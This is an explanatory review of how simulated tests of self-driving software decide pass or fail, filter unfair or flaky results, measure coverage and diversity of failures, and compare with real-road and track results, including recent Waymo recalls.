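The failure is stronger evidence of a fault if the software chooses its own speed. A car can take the 30-metre bend at about 56 kilometres per hour, and slowing from 70 to 56 takes less than 12 metres at a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. A driving system that could see the bend 50 metres ahead and did not slow down has made a mistake. In the 2024 competition, BeamNG.AI could choose any speed up to 70 kilometres per hour. A fair check for such a driver has to consider the approach as well as the bend.

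### How the tolerance changes the verdict

The 2024 competition used different oracles for its two driving systems. BeamNG.AI failed if more than 85 per cent of the car was outside the lane, while the threshold for Dave-2 was 10 per cent. Dave-2 also had a lower speed limit of 25 kilometres per hour, and Biagiola and Klikovits explain that the stricter tolerance was meant to trigger failures in the slower car.

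One invented drive shows how much this matters. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2 metres wide and parallel to the lane. Its outer side reaches the line when the middle of the car is 0.75 metres from the lane centre. The share outside is then the remaining distance divided by the car's width:

| Time | Distance from lane centre | Share of car outside |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | 0.3 m | 0% |
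| 4.5 s | 0.9 m | 7.5% |
| 5.0 s | 1.5 m | 37.5% |
| 5.5 s | 1.2 m | 22.5% |
| 6.0 s | 0.5 m | 0% |

The drive fails with a tolerance of 10 per cent and passes with a tolerance of 85 per cent. With the higher tolerance, a car could pass with 80 per cent of its width in the oncoming lane. Failure counts are therefore comparable only if they use the same tolerance. If the simulator saves the car's positions, a tester can recalculate the verdicts for several tolerances without repeating any drives.

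The problem extends to shared collections of tests. The 32,580 recorded road tests in *ICST Tool Competition 2025* come in 36 suites, each with its own combination of generator, driver settings and definition of failure. Between 22 and 56 per cent of the tests a program picked at random were failures, depending on the suite. The different definitions of failure probably explain some of that range, but the generators and driver settings varied too.

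### Do people agree with the oracle?

*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 50 people rated the safety of each simulated drive from 1 to 5. The participants watched drives in BeamNG and CARLA, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, both from outside the car and from the driver's seat. After a warm-up, they saw one road without obstacles and one with them. In some CARLA tests, they could also control the speed.

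The participants rated drives that passed the out-of-bounds test as safer than drives that failed it. Obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings of drives that passed, but they made drives that failed seem much less safe (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶). Participants' comments suggest this was because the car had hit obstacles or driven over them without slowing down. The out-of-bounds rule does not cover collisions.

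The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because each person rated several drives and the test treats those ratings as independent. Most participants also came from academic computer science. The study still supports using lane departures as one sign of danger, but not as a complete measure of it.

People also reported feeling safer when they could control the speed (p = 0.013), although the software still steered. The headset made no significant difference (p = 0.16).

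Birchler and colleagues also give examples of dangerous drives that pass because the car stays in its lane. In BeamNG, a car ignored a speed bump and approached solid posts at 50 kilometres per hour. In CARLA, a car drove through a red light. Separate oracles for collisions, speed and traffic lights would catch more of these cases, but they need data from a period of time, because a single image of a car beside a red light cannot show whether the light changed before or after the car passed it.

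### Passing by luck

A test can also be too easy, letting a car pass without having responded to the difficulty being tested. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call this false acceptance in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. For example, if the light is green when the car arrives, the test doesn't show whether the car would stop at a red one.

In one worked example, two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed. If the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point, the cars can collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If the tested car starts 50 metres away and the generator places the other car anywhere between 0 and 100 metres away with equal probability, a driving system that ignores other traffic will pass 80 per cent of the tests.

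Li and colleagues therefore recommend scenes in which the tested car will fail unless it changes its speed. They also want the oracle to check progress, since a car can avoid every collision by not moving. In their tests, Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7 per cent of the merges with a yield sign.

### Crashes that the tested car could not avoid

The opposite error, false rejection, occurs when the software fails a test that no driver could pass. Li and colleagues collected figures from earlier studies on how often the tested car was not to blame for a crash:

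| Test method | Crashes | Tested car not to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, other vehicles respond to the tested car | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, other vehicles follow preset paths | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA's benchmark, random starting positions | 104 | 25 (24%) |

The percentages come from different driving systems and different people assigning blame, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they do show that a raw crash count can be almost meaningless. scenoRITA also gives other road users preset paths, so its advantage over random generation is hard to interpret without knowing who caused the violations.

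AV-Fuzzer's result shows that letting the other vehicles react does not solve the problem by itself. According to Li and colleagues, designing a generator that makes these vehicles dangerous but still leaves the tested car a way out is as hard as designing a safe driving system. They prefer short scenes in which the tested car has to give way. The other vehicles then only need to obey the traffic rules, and any collision is the tested car's responsibility, as long as it had a safe option at the start.

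An avoidability check determines whether it had one. Suppose the tested car is approaching a road where another car has priority, and a third car is standing still beyond the crossing. The tested car can wait safely if its braking distance is no longer than its distance to the crossing. It can go safely if it meets two conditions:

- It reaches the crossing before the car with priority does.
- It can then stop before it hits the stationary car.

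For example, suppose a car is 20 metres from the crossing and travelling at 5 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared and brake at 5. It can stop in 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5 metres, so waiting is safe. If it goes, it reaches the crossing after 2.5 seconds at 11.2 metres per second. For this to be safe, a car with priority travelling at 15 metres per second must be at least 37 metres away, and any stationary car ahead must be at least 12.5 metres beyond the crossing. If the car with priority is only 30 metres away, going is unsafe but waiting is safe, so a collision counts as a failure.

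Suppose the tested car starts 2 metres from the crossing at the same speed, and the car with priority is 5 metres away. The tested car needs 2.5 metres to stop and 0.37 seconds to reach the crossing, while the other car arrives in 0.33 seconds. The tested car can neither stop before the crossing nor reach it first, so the tester should discard the scene. This calculation treats cars as points, but a real check has to add their lengths and some margin.

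For more complex scenes, a tester can look for a safe path by running a separate driving program, called a reference controller, or by using a constraint solver. If either finds one, the crash was avoidable. If neither does, the scene may still be fair, because the tested software might be better than the reference controller. A tester who discards all such scenes may lose the hardest fair ones.

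Similar crashes can inflate the count of failures even when the software is to blame. DoppelTest gives every vehicle the driving system under test and starts them all from rest, which avoids many impossible situations. It produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but Li and colleagues report that only four were distinct. The others differed from these only in objects that should not have affected the tested car.

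### How the starting point changes the result

Testers often assume that a driving system that passes a hard test will also pass an easier version of it. Li and colleagues checked this assumption for eight systems by varying the distances of the other vehicles at merges, lane changes and intersections. Four, including Apollo and Autoware, consist of separate modules, and the other four are neural networks that turn sensor data into driving decisions.

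Five of the eight systems, Apollo and all four neural networks, crashed in some scenes after passing harder ones. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of the tests for the kinds of scene affected. In one case without a crash, a neural network merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, the network waited for both, although the second car should not have mattered.

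A driving system can also behave differently if a test starts in the middle of a drive that it has already completed safely. CARLA's built-in autopilot started at 5 metres per second and crossed an intersection ahead of another car. After 2.7 metres it had reached 6.3 metres per second. When the researchers started a new test from that point, with the same speeds and positions, the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the other car.

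Braking depended on the starting speed in the same way. When Apollo started braking at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. Seven of the eight systems had inconsistent braking, and all eight had inconsistent acceleration.

These results are a good reason not to infer that a system will succeed in a whole range of scenes because it passed one hard test. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that strong safety guarantees are impossible unless developers design driving systems to be consistent. Their conclusion is convincing for guarantees that depend on such inferences, but it does not rule out estimating failure rates from random scenes.

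### When the same test gives different results

A tester has to rule out the simulator as the cause of an inconsistency before blaming the software. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another although neither the test nor the software has changed. Osikowicz and colleagues looked for flaky tests in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera images and lidar. They cut the long routes of a standard benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each, ran each scenario ten times and counted eight kinds of violation, such as collisions and running red lights.

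The counts changed between runs in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31 per cent). At one four-way stop, the tested car met a red car. In some runs it got through safely, in others it hit the red car, and in others neither car could move. The most variable scenario involved a bug. The car drove through a solid street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported from zero to five collisions.

The 31 per cent overstates how often the verdict would change, because a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky even though it always fails. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

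Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 procedurally generated scenes in MetaDrive, again ten times each. None was flaky, and even the vehicles' paths were identical across runs. This shows that a randomly generated scene can give perfectly repeatable results if the seed stays the same. The results are not directly comparable with those from CARLA, because MetaDrive's scenes were simpler and the driver was different.

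One likely cause of flakiness is that simulators do several calculations at once, which may finish in a different order each time. The order can change the result even in addition, because computers round decimal numbers. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can grow until one car reaches a junction slightly earlier and another waits. Simulators that schedule events by the real clock can also behave differently on a slower computer.

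*SensoDat* (2024), which describes a collection of simulated drives, points out that the test code alone can make a test flaky. The software under test may also make random choices. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a lift controller that uses a genetic algorithm in an otherwise deterministic simulator.

### Repeating tests and reviewing failures

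Many testers discard flaky tests. This is wasteful, because a test that fails three times in ten may show that the software is close to its limit. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed few alternatives, and suggests giving more weight to results on which two simulators agree.

Repeating a test gives a failure rate instead of a single pass or fail. If a car crashes in 20 per cent of runs, ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20 per cent for one run. Ten passes do not prove that the car is safe in that scene, because the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

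Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. These preliminary runs take at least 25 hours if each lasts five minutes. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) investigated whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer repeats.

Repetition is especially important after a search. A search that simulates each road once will favour roads that happened to score highly in that run. If it produces 90 failures and each drive takes 48 seconds, rerunning each failure ten times takes 12 hours. An avoidability calculation needs no simulation, so doing it first can save much of that time.

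People can then watch the remaining failures for problems that the checks missed, such as a barrier that isn't solid or a car that appears from nowhere. But *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* warns that experts' verdicts depend on their experience, so it helps to have two people judge each failure separately and discuss any disagreements. Some researchers now use language models to decide who caused a crash, but Li and colleagues note that the models' conclusions sometimes differ from people's.

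## Measuring what a set of generated scenes covers

After a tester discards the unfair crashes and repeats the flaky tests, 40 genuine failures may remain. All 40 could be the same mistake on the same sort of bend, so the count doesn't measure how much the tests explored. Coverage measures address this problem, but researchers use "coverage" for three different quantities.

Input coverage counts the settings that the tester gives the generator. Pairwise testing, for example, aims to cover every pair of settings. Testers can compute input coverage before running any simulation and use it to find settings nobody has tried. It does not show what the settings produced, because the validity check may reject most of the roads generated from some settings.

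Feature coverage counts properties of the finished scenes or the drives through them, such as the sharpest bend on the road or how much the car steered. A tester can use it to compare generators with completely different settings, or to compare generated roads with imported ones. It shows which kinds of scene are missing, but not whether the scenes were difficult for the car.

Failure coverage counts the different ways in which the driving system failed. This is closest to what a repair team needs, but nobody knows how many ways of failing exist, so the count can't be compared with a total. The count also depends on the driving system. If engineers repair every fault that a set of tests exposes, the set's failure coverage drops to zero even though the tests haven't changed. Failure coverage is therefore useful for comparing generators on one driving system, but not for judging how thoroughly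 a good system has been tested.

### The range of JunctionArt's junctions

Muktadir and colleagues measured JunctionArt's feature coverage using expressive range analysis, a method first applied to generators of computer game levels. The method reduces each of a large number of generated objects to a few numbers and plots how often each value occurs.

The researchers generated maps 2 kilometres square until they had 10,000 junctions between two-lane roads and 10,000 between roads with random numbers of lanes. They measured three things for a car arriving on each road:

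- Field of view is twice the largest angle between the car's heading and a straight line to the end of any other road at the junction. It measures how wide an area the car has to watch.
- Maximum curvature describes the sharpest turn that the car may have to make.
- Corner deviation is the largest angle between the line of sight to another road's end and the direction in which that road leads away. When it is large, the car may detect the start of the road but not the vehicles farther along it.

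A junction's conflict area is the total area where the paths of different lanes overlap, which is where vehicles can collide. Muktadir and colleagues prefer it to counting the points where paths cross, because the size of the overlap can differ greatly between crossings. Two lanes 3.5 metres wide that cross at a right angle share 3.5² = 12.25 square metres. If they cross at 30 degrees, they share 12.25 / sin 30° = 24.5 square metres. The conflict ratio is the conflict area divided by the total area of the lanes in the junction.

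The junctions varied widely, with fields of view of up to about 300 degrees. At that maximum, another road began 150 degrees from the car's heading, well behind the driver's shoulder. Junctions with more roads typically had wider fields of view and larger corner deviations. Very few junctions had six or seven roads, so a tester interested in those would need a larger sample.

Plotting two measures together shows combinations that are rare even though each value is common on its own. JunctionArt seldom produced junctions with both a wide field of view and a large conflict area, but it could combine a wide field of view with a high conflict ratio. Separate plots of each measure would not show that the first combination is rare. None of the plots can show that the generator never makes a certain kind of junction. JunctionArt's algorithm cannot produce Kelley Square, for example, but that junction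 might have ordinary values on every measure.

The curvature figures are hard to interpret. The printed formula defines maximum curvature as the difference between the car's heading when it arrives and when it leaves, which would be 90 degrees for a right-angle turn. Yet the reported values peak near 5, 10 and 15 degrees and rarely exceed 20. The program may have measured something else, such as the change in heading per metre.

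The plots are also not evidence of realism. Muktadir and colleagues wanted more unusual junctions than a real town contains, so they did not copy the frequencies found in real road networks.

### Scoring one junction

The researchers combined the three measures for an arriving car into a complexity score:

complexity = 0.5 C + 0.25 V + 0.25 D

C is the curvature, V the field of view and D the corner deviation, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

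rescaled value = (value − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

The smallest and largest values come from the whole set of junctions.

Suppose a car arrives at a three-way junction. One road continues almost straight ahead. The other begins 80 degrees to the left of the car's heading and leads away at 130 degrees to it, so it doubles back. The field of view is 2 × 80 = 160 degrees and the corner deviation is 130 − 80 = 50 degrees. With an invented curvature and invented limits for the set, the calculation is:

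| Measure | This junction | Smallest in set | Largest in set | Rescaled | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 14 | 2 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| Field of view | 160 | 20 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Corner deviation | 50 | 0 | 125 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |

The score is 0.525 for a car arriving on this road and would be different for a car arriving on either of the other roads. As a rule of thumb, Muktadir and colleagues call a junction very complex if its roads score above 0.5, and almost half of their junctions met that threshold.

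The rescaling makes this threshold unstable. If the generator produced one more junction, with a curvature of 32, the rescaled curvature of the example junction would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and its score from 0.525 to 0.425. The example junction would no longer count as very complex, even though it had not changed. For the same reason, a tester can't compare the scores of two generators unless both are rescaled with the same limits.

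A more serious problem is that nobody ran a driving system through these junctions. The researchers assumed that a high score means a difficult junction, and they chose the weights without failure data. The assumption is plausible for sharp turns, but field of view may matter much more to a car with one forward camera than to one with sensors all round. A tester could check the assumption by simulating junctions with low, medium and high scores and comparing the failure rates. Li did this for the generated garages, and among the easier ones the failure rate did not visibly change with the difficulty score.

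### Sorting failures into cells and clusters

In the 2024 tool competition, Biagiola and Klikovits measured the variety of failures instead of the variety of scenes. They described each failure by the road's maximum curvature, its direction coverage (roughly how many different directions the road takes), how much the steering angle varied, and the car's average position across the lane.

They calculated these features only from the 30 metres before and after the point where the car left its lane. Otherwise, two identical failures could look different because of bends elsewhere on the road.

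Their first measure uses a feature map, a grid of feature combinations like DeepHyperion's. The score rises with the number of cells that contain at least one failure, so it depends strongly on cell size. With five intervals for each of the four features, the grid has 5⁴ = 625 cells, and 50 failures can fill at most 8 per cent of them. With ten intervals, it has 10,000 cells, and the same failures can fill at most 0.5 per cent. Some cells may also be impossible to fill, such as one for an almost straight stretch of road that takes many directions. A low percentage is therefore normal, and is meaningful only when compared with other results on the same grid.

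Clustering avoids a fixed grid by grouping failures that resemble each other:

1. A program called UMAP compresses the four features into two numbers, keeping similar failures close together.
2. The K-means algorithm divides the failures into K groups. It assigns each failure to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
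3. The program tries several values of K and keeps the one that separates the groups most clearly.

Biagiola and Klikovits then calculated two scores for each tool. Cluster coverage is the share of the K clusters that contain at least one of the tool's failures. Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread:

entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂ K

Here pⱼ is the share of the tool's failures that fall in cluster j. Suppose there are four clusters and a tool finds 20 failures. If five fall in each cluster, the entropy is 1. If 17 fall in one cluster and one in each of the others, the entropy is 0.42. Cluster coverage is 100 per cent in both cases, so entropy adds information about how evenly the failures are spread.

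### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Three tools entered the competition: OptAngle, which searches over the angles between road segments; AmbieGenVAE, which searches a learned latent space; and CRAG, which combines combinatorial sampling with search. Each ran six times for three hours on each driving system. The table shows averages per run.

| Driving system | Tool | Failures | Feature map | Cluster coverage | Entropy | Diversity score |
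|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI | AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| BeamNG.AI | CRAG | 41.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| BeamNG.AI | OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Dave-2 | AmbieGenVAE | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Dave-2 | CRAG | 16.8 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Dave-2 | OptAngle | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

On BeamNG.AI, OptAngle caused more than three times as many failures as AmbieGenVAE but filled less than half as much of the feature map. Nearly half of its valid roads made the car leave its lane, but mostly in similar ways. OptAngle might still suit a tester who wants many examples of one problem, but either of the other two is better for finding out how many different problems there are.

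The diversity score gives half its weight to the feature map and a quarter each to cluster coverage and entropy. For CRAG on Dave-2, this gives:

0.5 × 0.14 + 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.91 = 0.07 + 0.24 + 0.2275 ≈ 0.54

CRAG had the highest average diversity score across the two driving systems, at 0.41, compared with 0.24 for AmbieGenVAE and 0.13 for OptAngle. It ranked first only because of its results on Dave-2, since it scored slightly below AmbieGenVAE on BeamNG.AI.

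Biagiola and Klikovits formed the clusters from the failures of all three tools, so CRAG's cluster coverage of 0.96 does not account for kinds of failure that no tool found. CRAG also supplied about three-quarters of the Dave-2 failures, so it largely determined the clusters. If a fourth tool had found new kinds of failure, CRAG's score would probably have fallen.

The scores also imply that the clusters were much broader for one driving system than for the other. AmbieGenVAE found only 2.3 failures per run on Dave-2, so it reached at most 2.3 clusters on average. The clusters it reached made up 35 per cent of the total, so there were at most six clusters.

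For BeamNG.AI, there must have been far more clusters, roughly 80 or more, because AmbieGenVAE had a cluster coverage of 0.26 and an entropy of 0.70. A tool whose failures fall in a quarter of the clusters can reach an entropy of at most 0.50 if there are 16 clusters, 0.67 if there are 64 and 0.71 if there are 128. Covering almost all of six broad groups is much easier than covering almost all of 80 narrow ones, yet the final ranking gives both results the same weight.

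Clusters of failures also do not correspond one-to-one with faults in the software. One braking error might cause failures on several kinds of bend and so appear in several clusters, and two separate errors might share a cluster because they cause similar departures from the lane. Engineers can tell these cases apart only by examining the software, or by repairing one fault and checking which failures disappear.

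### Which features go with failures

Before measuring coverage, a tester has to choose which features to use, and a poor choice makes the result useless. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, published in March 2026, uses instance space analysis to choose features based on test results.

The researchers took 6,122 recorded lane-keeping tests from the SensoDat collection, half of which had ended in failure. For each test they calculated 200 features, 19 from the shape of the road and 181 from the car's sensors. They dropped every feature whose correlation with the outcome was weaker than 0.3, which left 16. They then grouped similar features, tried combinations with one feature from each group, and kept the ten features that best predicted the outcome.

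The program next places every test on a flat map. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the ten features, or Z = AF, where F holds the features of all the tests, A the weights and Z the coordinates. The program chooses the weights to minimise

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖²

Y holds the outcomes, and B and C turn the coordinates back into estimates of the features and outcomes. The first term is small if the map preserves the features, and the second is small if the map separates failures from passes. An empty patch on the finished map represents a combination of features that the tester has not tried.

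These are some of the strongest correlations with failure:

| Feature | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the road | Road | −0.71 |
| Number of left turns | Road | −0.59 |
| Area covered by curves | Road | −0.46 |
| Largest angle on the road | Road | −0.35 |
| Greatest height of the car | Drive | 0.47 |
| Largest steering input | Drive | 0.44 |
| Variation in steering | Drive | 0.39 |
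| Variation in use of stability control | Drive | 0.35 |

The researchers conclude that failures typically occur where a long straight leads into a sharp bend. The car gains speed on the straight and then has to steer abruptly. The abrupt steering makes the car lean, which slightly raises its measured height, and it also activates the stability control, which keeps a car from skidding. The increase in height and the activation of stability control are therefore signs that a failure is under way rather than causes of it.

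The negative correlation for road length looks odd, because a longer road gives the car more opportunities to fail. One possible explanation is that a long road fits on the small test map only if it has many bends, which keep the car slow. The negative correlation for the largest angle is another reason not to rely on a single feature. A sharp bend is dangerous mainly when the car arrives fast, so a coverage measure based on curvature alone would treat dangerous and harmless bends the same. The competition's 30-metre window has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether the straight before a bend is 30 metres long or 100. The two steering and position features may partly compensate for this.

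The researchers also trained five kinds of machine learning model to predict failures. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With all ten features, 95.8 per cent of the tests it flagged were failures, and it found 91.5 per cent of all failures. Half of the features come from the car's sensors and exist only once the car has driven, so they can't help to choose tests without simulating them, which is the use the researchers propose. With the road features alone, the figures are 91.1 and 86.9 per cent.

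Even these figures are optimistic for everyday use, because half of the tests in the experiment were failures. If only 100 of 1,000 new roads caused a failure, the same error rates would give 87 correct warnings and about 76 false ones, so 53 per cent of the warnings would be right.

The findings come from one lane-keeping system in one simulator, on single roads without traffic, weather or junctions. They give someone testing lane keeping a good reason to measure the straight section before each bend. Someone testing a complete driving stack would have to repeat the analysis with features that describe other road users.

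### Conditions outside the chosen dimensions

Every coverage figure depends on the dimensions the tester chose. A set of roads could fill a map of curvature and steering without including a wet road, pedestrian or traffic cone. Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how specific the conditions for a failure can be.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In six events in April, cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The report attributes this to a failure to recognise the construction zone, the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

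If a tester has only one on-or-off parameter for roadworks, a few cones beside a quiet city street are enough to cover the "on" setting. A test closer to the May events might need four conditions at once: a freeway, a lane closed by cones, a gap wide enough to drive through and another hazard to avoid. Even if the tester had a separate yes-or-no parameter for each condition, five scenes could cover every pair of values without including a scene where all four conditions hold.

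The flooding recall shows that the choice of what to measure matters too. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The car would have passed a test of whether it detects water. To expose the problem, a tester would have needed to vary the water depth and the speed limit, and check whether the car stopped. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, which reduces the range of conditions the software has to handle but does not improve how it handles them.

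Waymo changed its software for the construction zones, and every affected car had the update by 29 June. In November, however, the company issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight further incidents between 1 October and 6 November, citing the regulator's notice. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

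California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November. Waymo said the incidents at the roadworks near Burlingame had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The recurrence suggests that the June repair did not cover the full range of lane closures the cars would meet. Tests that recreate the 13 known events from April and May would cover only 13 points in that range.

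The recalls do not show what Waymo had simulated. Its tests may never have included a freeway lane closed by cones, in which case they lacked a dimension. If they included many such lanes and the simulated cars stayed out of them, then the simulated cars behaved differently from the real ones, and more scenes of the same kind would not have helped.

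## Whether failures in generated scenes carry over to real roads

A simulated car can behave differently from a real one even when the scene is an accurate copy of the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can mislead a tester. If the simulator makes driving too easy, the driving system passes tests it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence. It can also cause failures that would not happen in reality, and these false alarms send engineers searching the driving system for a defect that isn't there.

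### Which parts of realism a generator controls

Mütsch and colleagues divide realism into content, behaviour and perception. A finer division is more useful for generated scenes, because different programs produce the different parts:

| Part of realism | Example of a mismatch | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | A bend tighter than engineers would build | The generator |
| Appearance | Asphalt without patches or worn markings | The generator picks objects, weather and light, and the simulator draws them |
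| Sensor signals | A simulated lidar that returns too few points | The simulator's sensor models |
| Vehicle physics | A car that turns more tightly than the real one | The simulator's vehicle model, though the generator may set slopes and surfaces |
| Behaviour of others | A pedestrian who never hesitates | Scripts or a traffic model, though the generator usually sets the starting positions |

In a conventional simulator, the generator fully controls only the first of these parts, so even a perfectly realistic road can't make up for a bad tyre model. The division is less clear for world models, where one network may produce several of the parts at once.

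How much each part matters depends on the software under test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that practitioners judge a simulator by its purpose. A simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, partly because shadows, reflections and sensor effects are hard to reproduce.

Research on the reality gap has paid little attention to roads, the part of a scene that road generators control. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap in 2026 and found that 56 dealt with camera perception, 50 with the realism of other traffic, and only 11 with the realism of roads and their surroundings. One reason may be that a simulator can copy a known road's shape quite accurately. It is harder to establish whether invented roads resemble the roads a car will drive on.

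### Repeating simulated tests with a full-size car

The most direct check is to pick scenarios in simulation and repeat them with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, with a Lincoln car running Apollo. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, pausing partway. For the simulations, the researchers built a virtual copy of the site, called a digital twin, from laser scans and photographs.

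A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the car. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests for the track and ran them 23 times in total:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
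|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, the car behaved unsafely in 5 of the 8 runs (62.5 per cent) that had been classed as unsafe in simulation, and safely in 14 of the 15 (93.3 per cent) classed as safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy because Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second.

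This is good evidence that simulation can find tests worth running on a track, but the percentages are very uncertain. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 24 to 91 per cent for the unsafe verdicts and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the safe ones. The eight unsafe runs repeat only two tests, so they are not independent.

Simulation and track tests can also produce the same verdict when the distances involved differ widely. In one test, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. In another, it was 4.78 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres on the track.

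Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the dummy's actual timing. On a measure that combines metres and seconds, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, but from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. Neither the dummy's timing nor random variation between simulations can explain a gap that large. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.

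The main limitation for procedural generation is that the experiment used an imported road scene and varied only the pedestrian, so it does not show whether failures on generated road layouts carry over to real roads. Testing that would require building the generated roads, or at least marking them out on a large paved area. The Apollo version also dates from January 2019, so its failures are weak evidence about current driving software.

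### Small cars and their simulated copies

Small cars make physical tests much cheaper. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with its digital twin on an 11-metre indoor track. They tested three lane-keeping networks, all of which could drive the track without failing, so they altered the camera images with blur, noise, artificial fog and other effects to cause failures.

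The researchers tried 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, and scored each failure by how early the car left the track and whether it recovered. The score was the same in simulation and on the physical car for 165 combinations (58 per cent), worse on the physical car for 76, and worse in simulation for 44. In a separate analysis of 86 settings that the simulated car had passed, the physical car failed 25, or 29 per cent.

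However, the researchers trained separate networks for the simulated and the physical car, using images from each environment. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the networks rather than from a fault in the simulator.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by running the same software in both environments. They again used a small car, and a program generated the simulated tracks from measurements of the real lane edges. One of the two driving systems was a neural network, trained on real images, that steered directly from the camera. The other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

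The researchers also tried two arrangements between simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended in failure:

| Course | Driving system | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
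|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on straights | Lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles in and after a bend | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles in and after a bend | Lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

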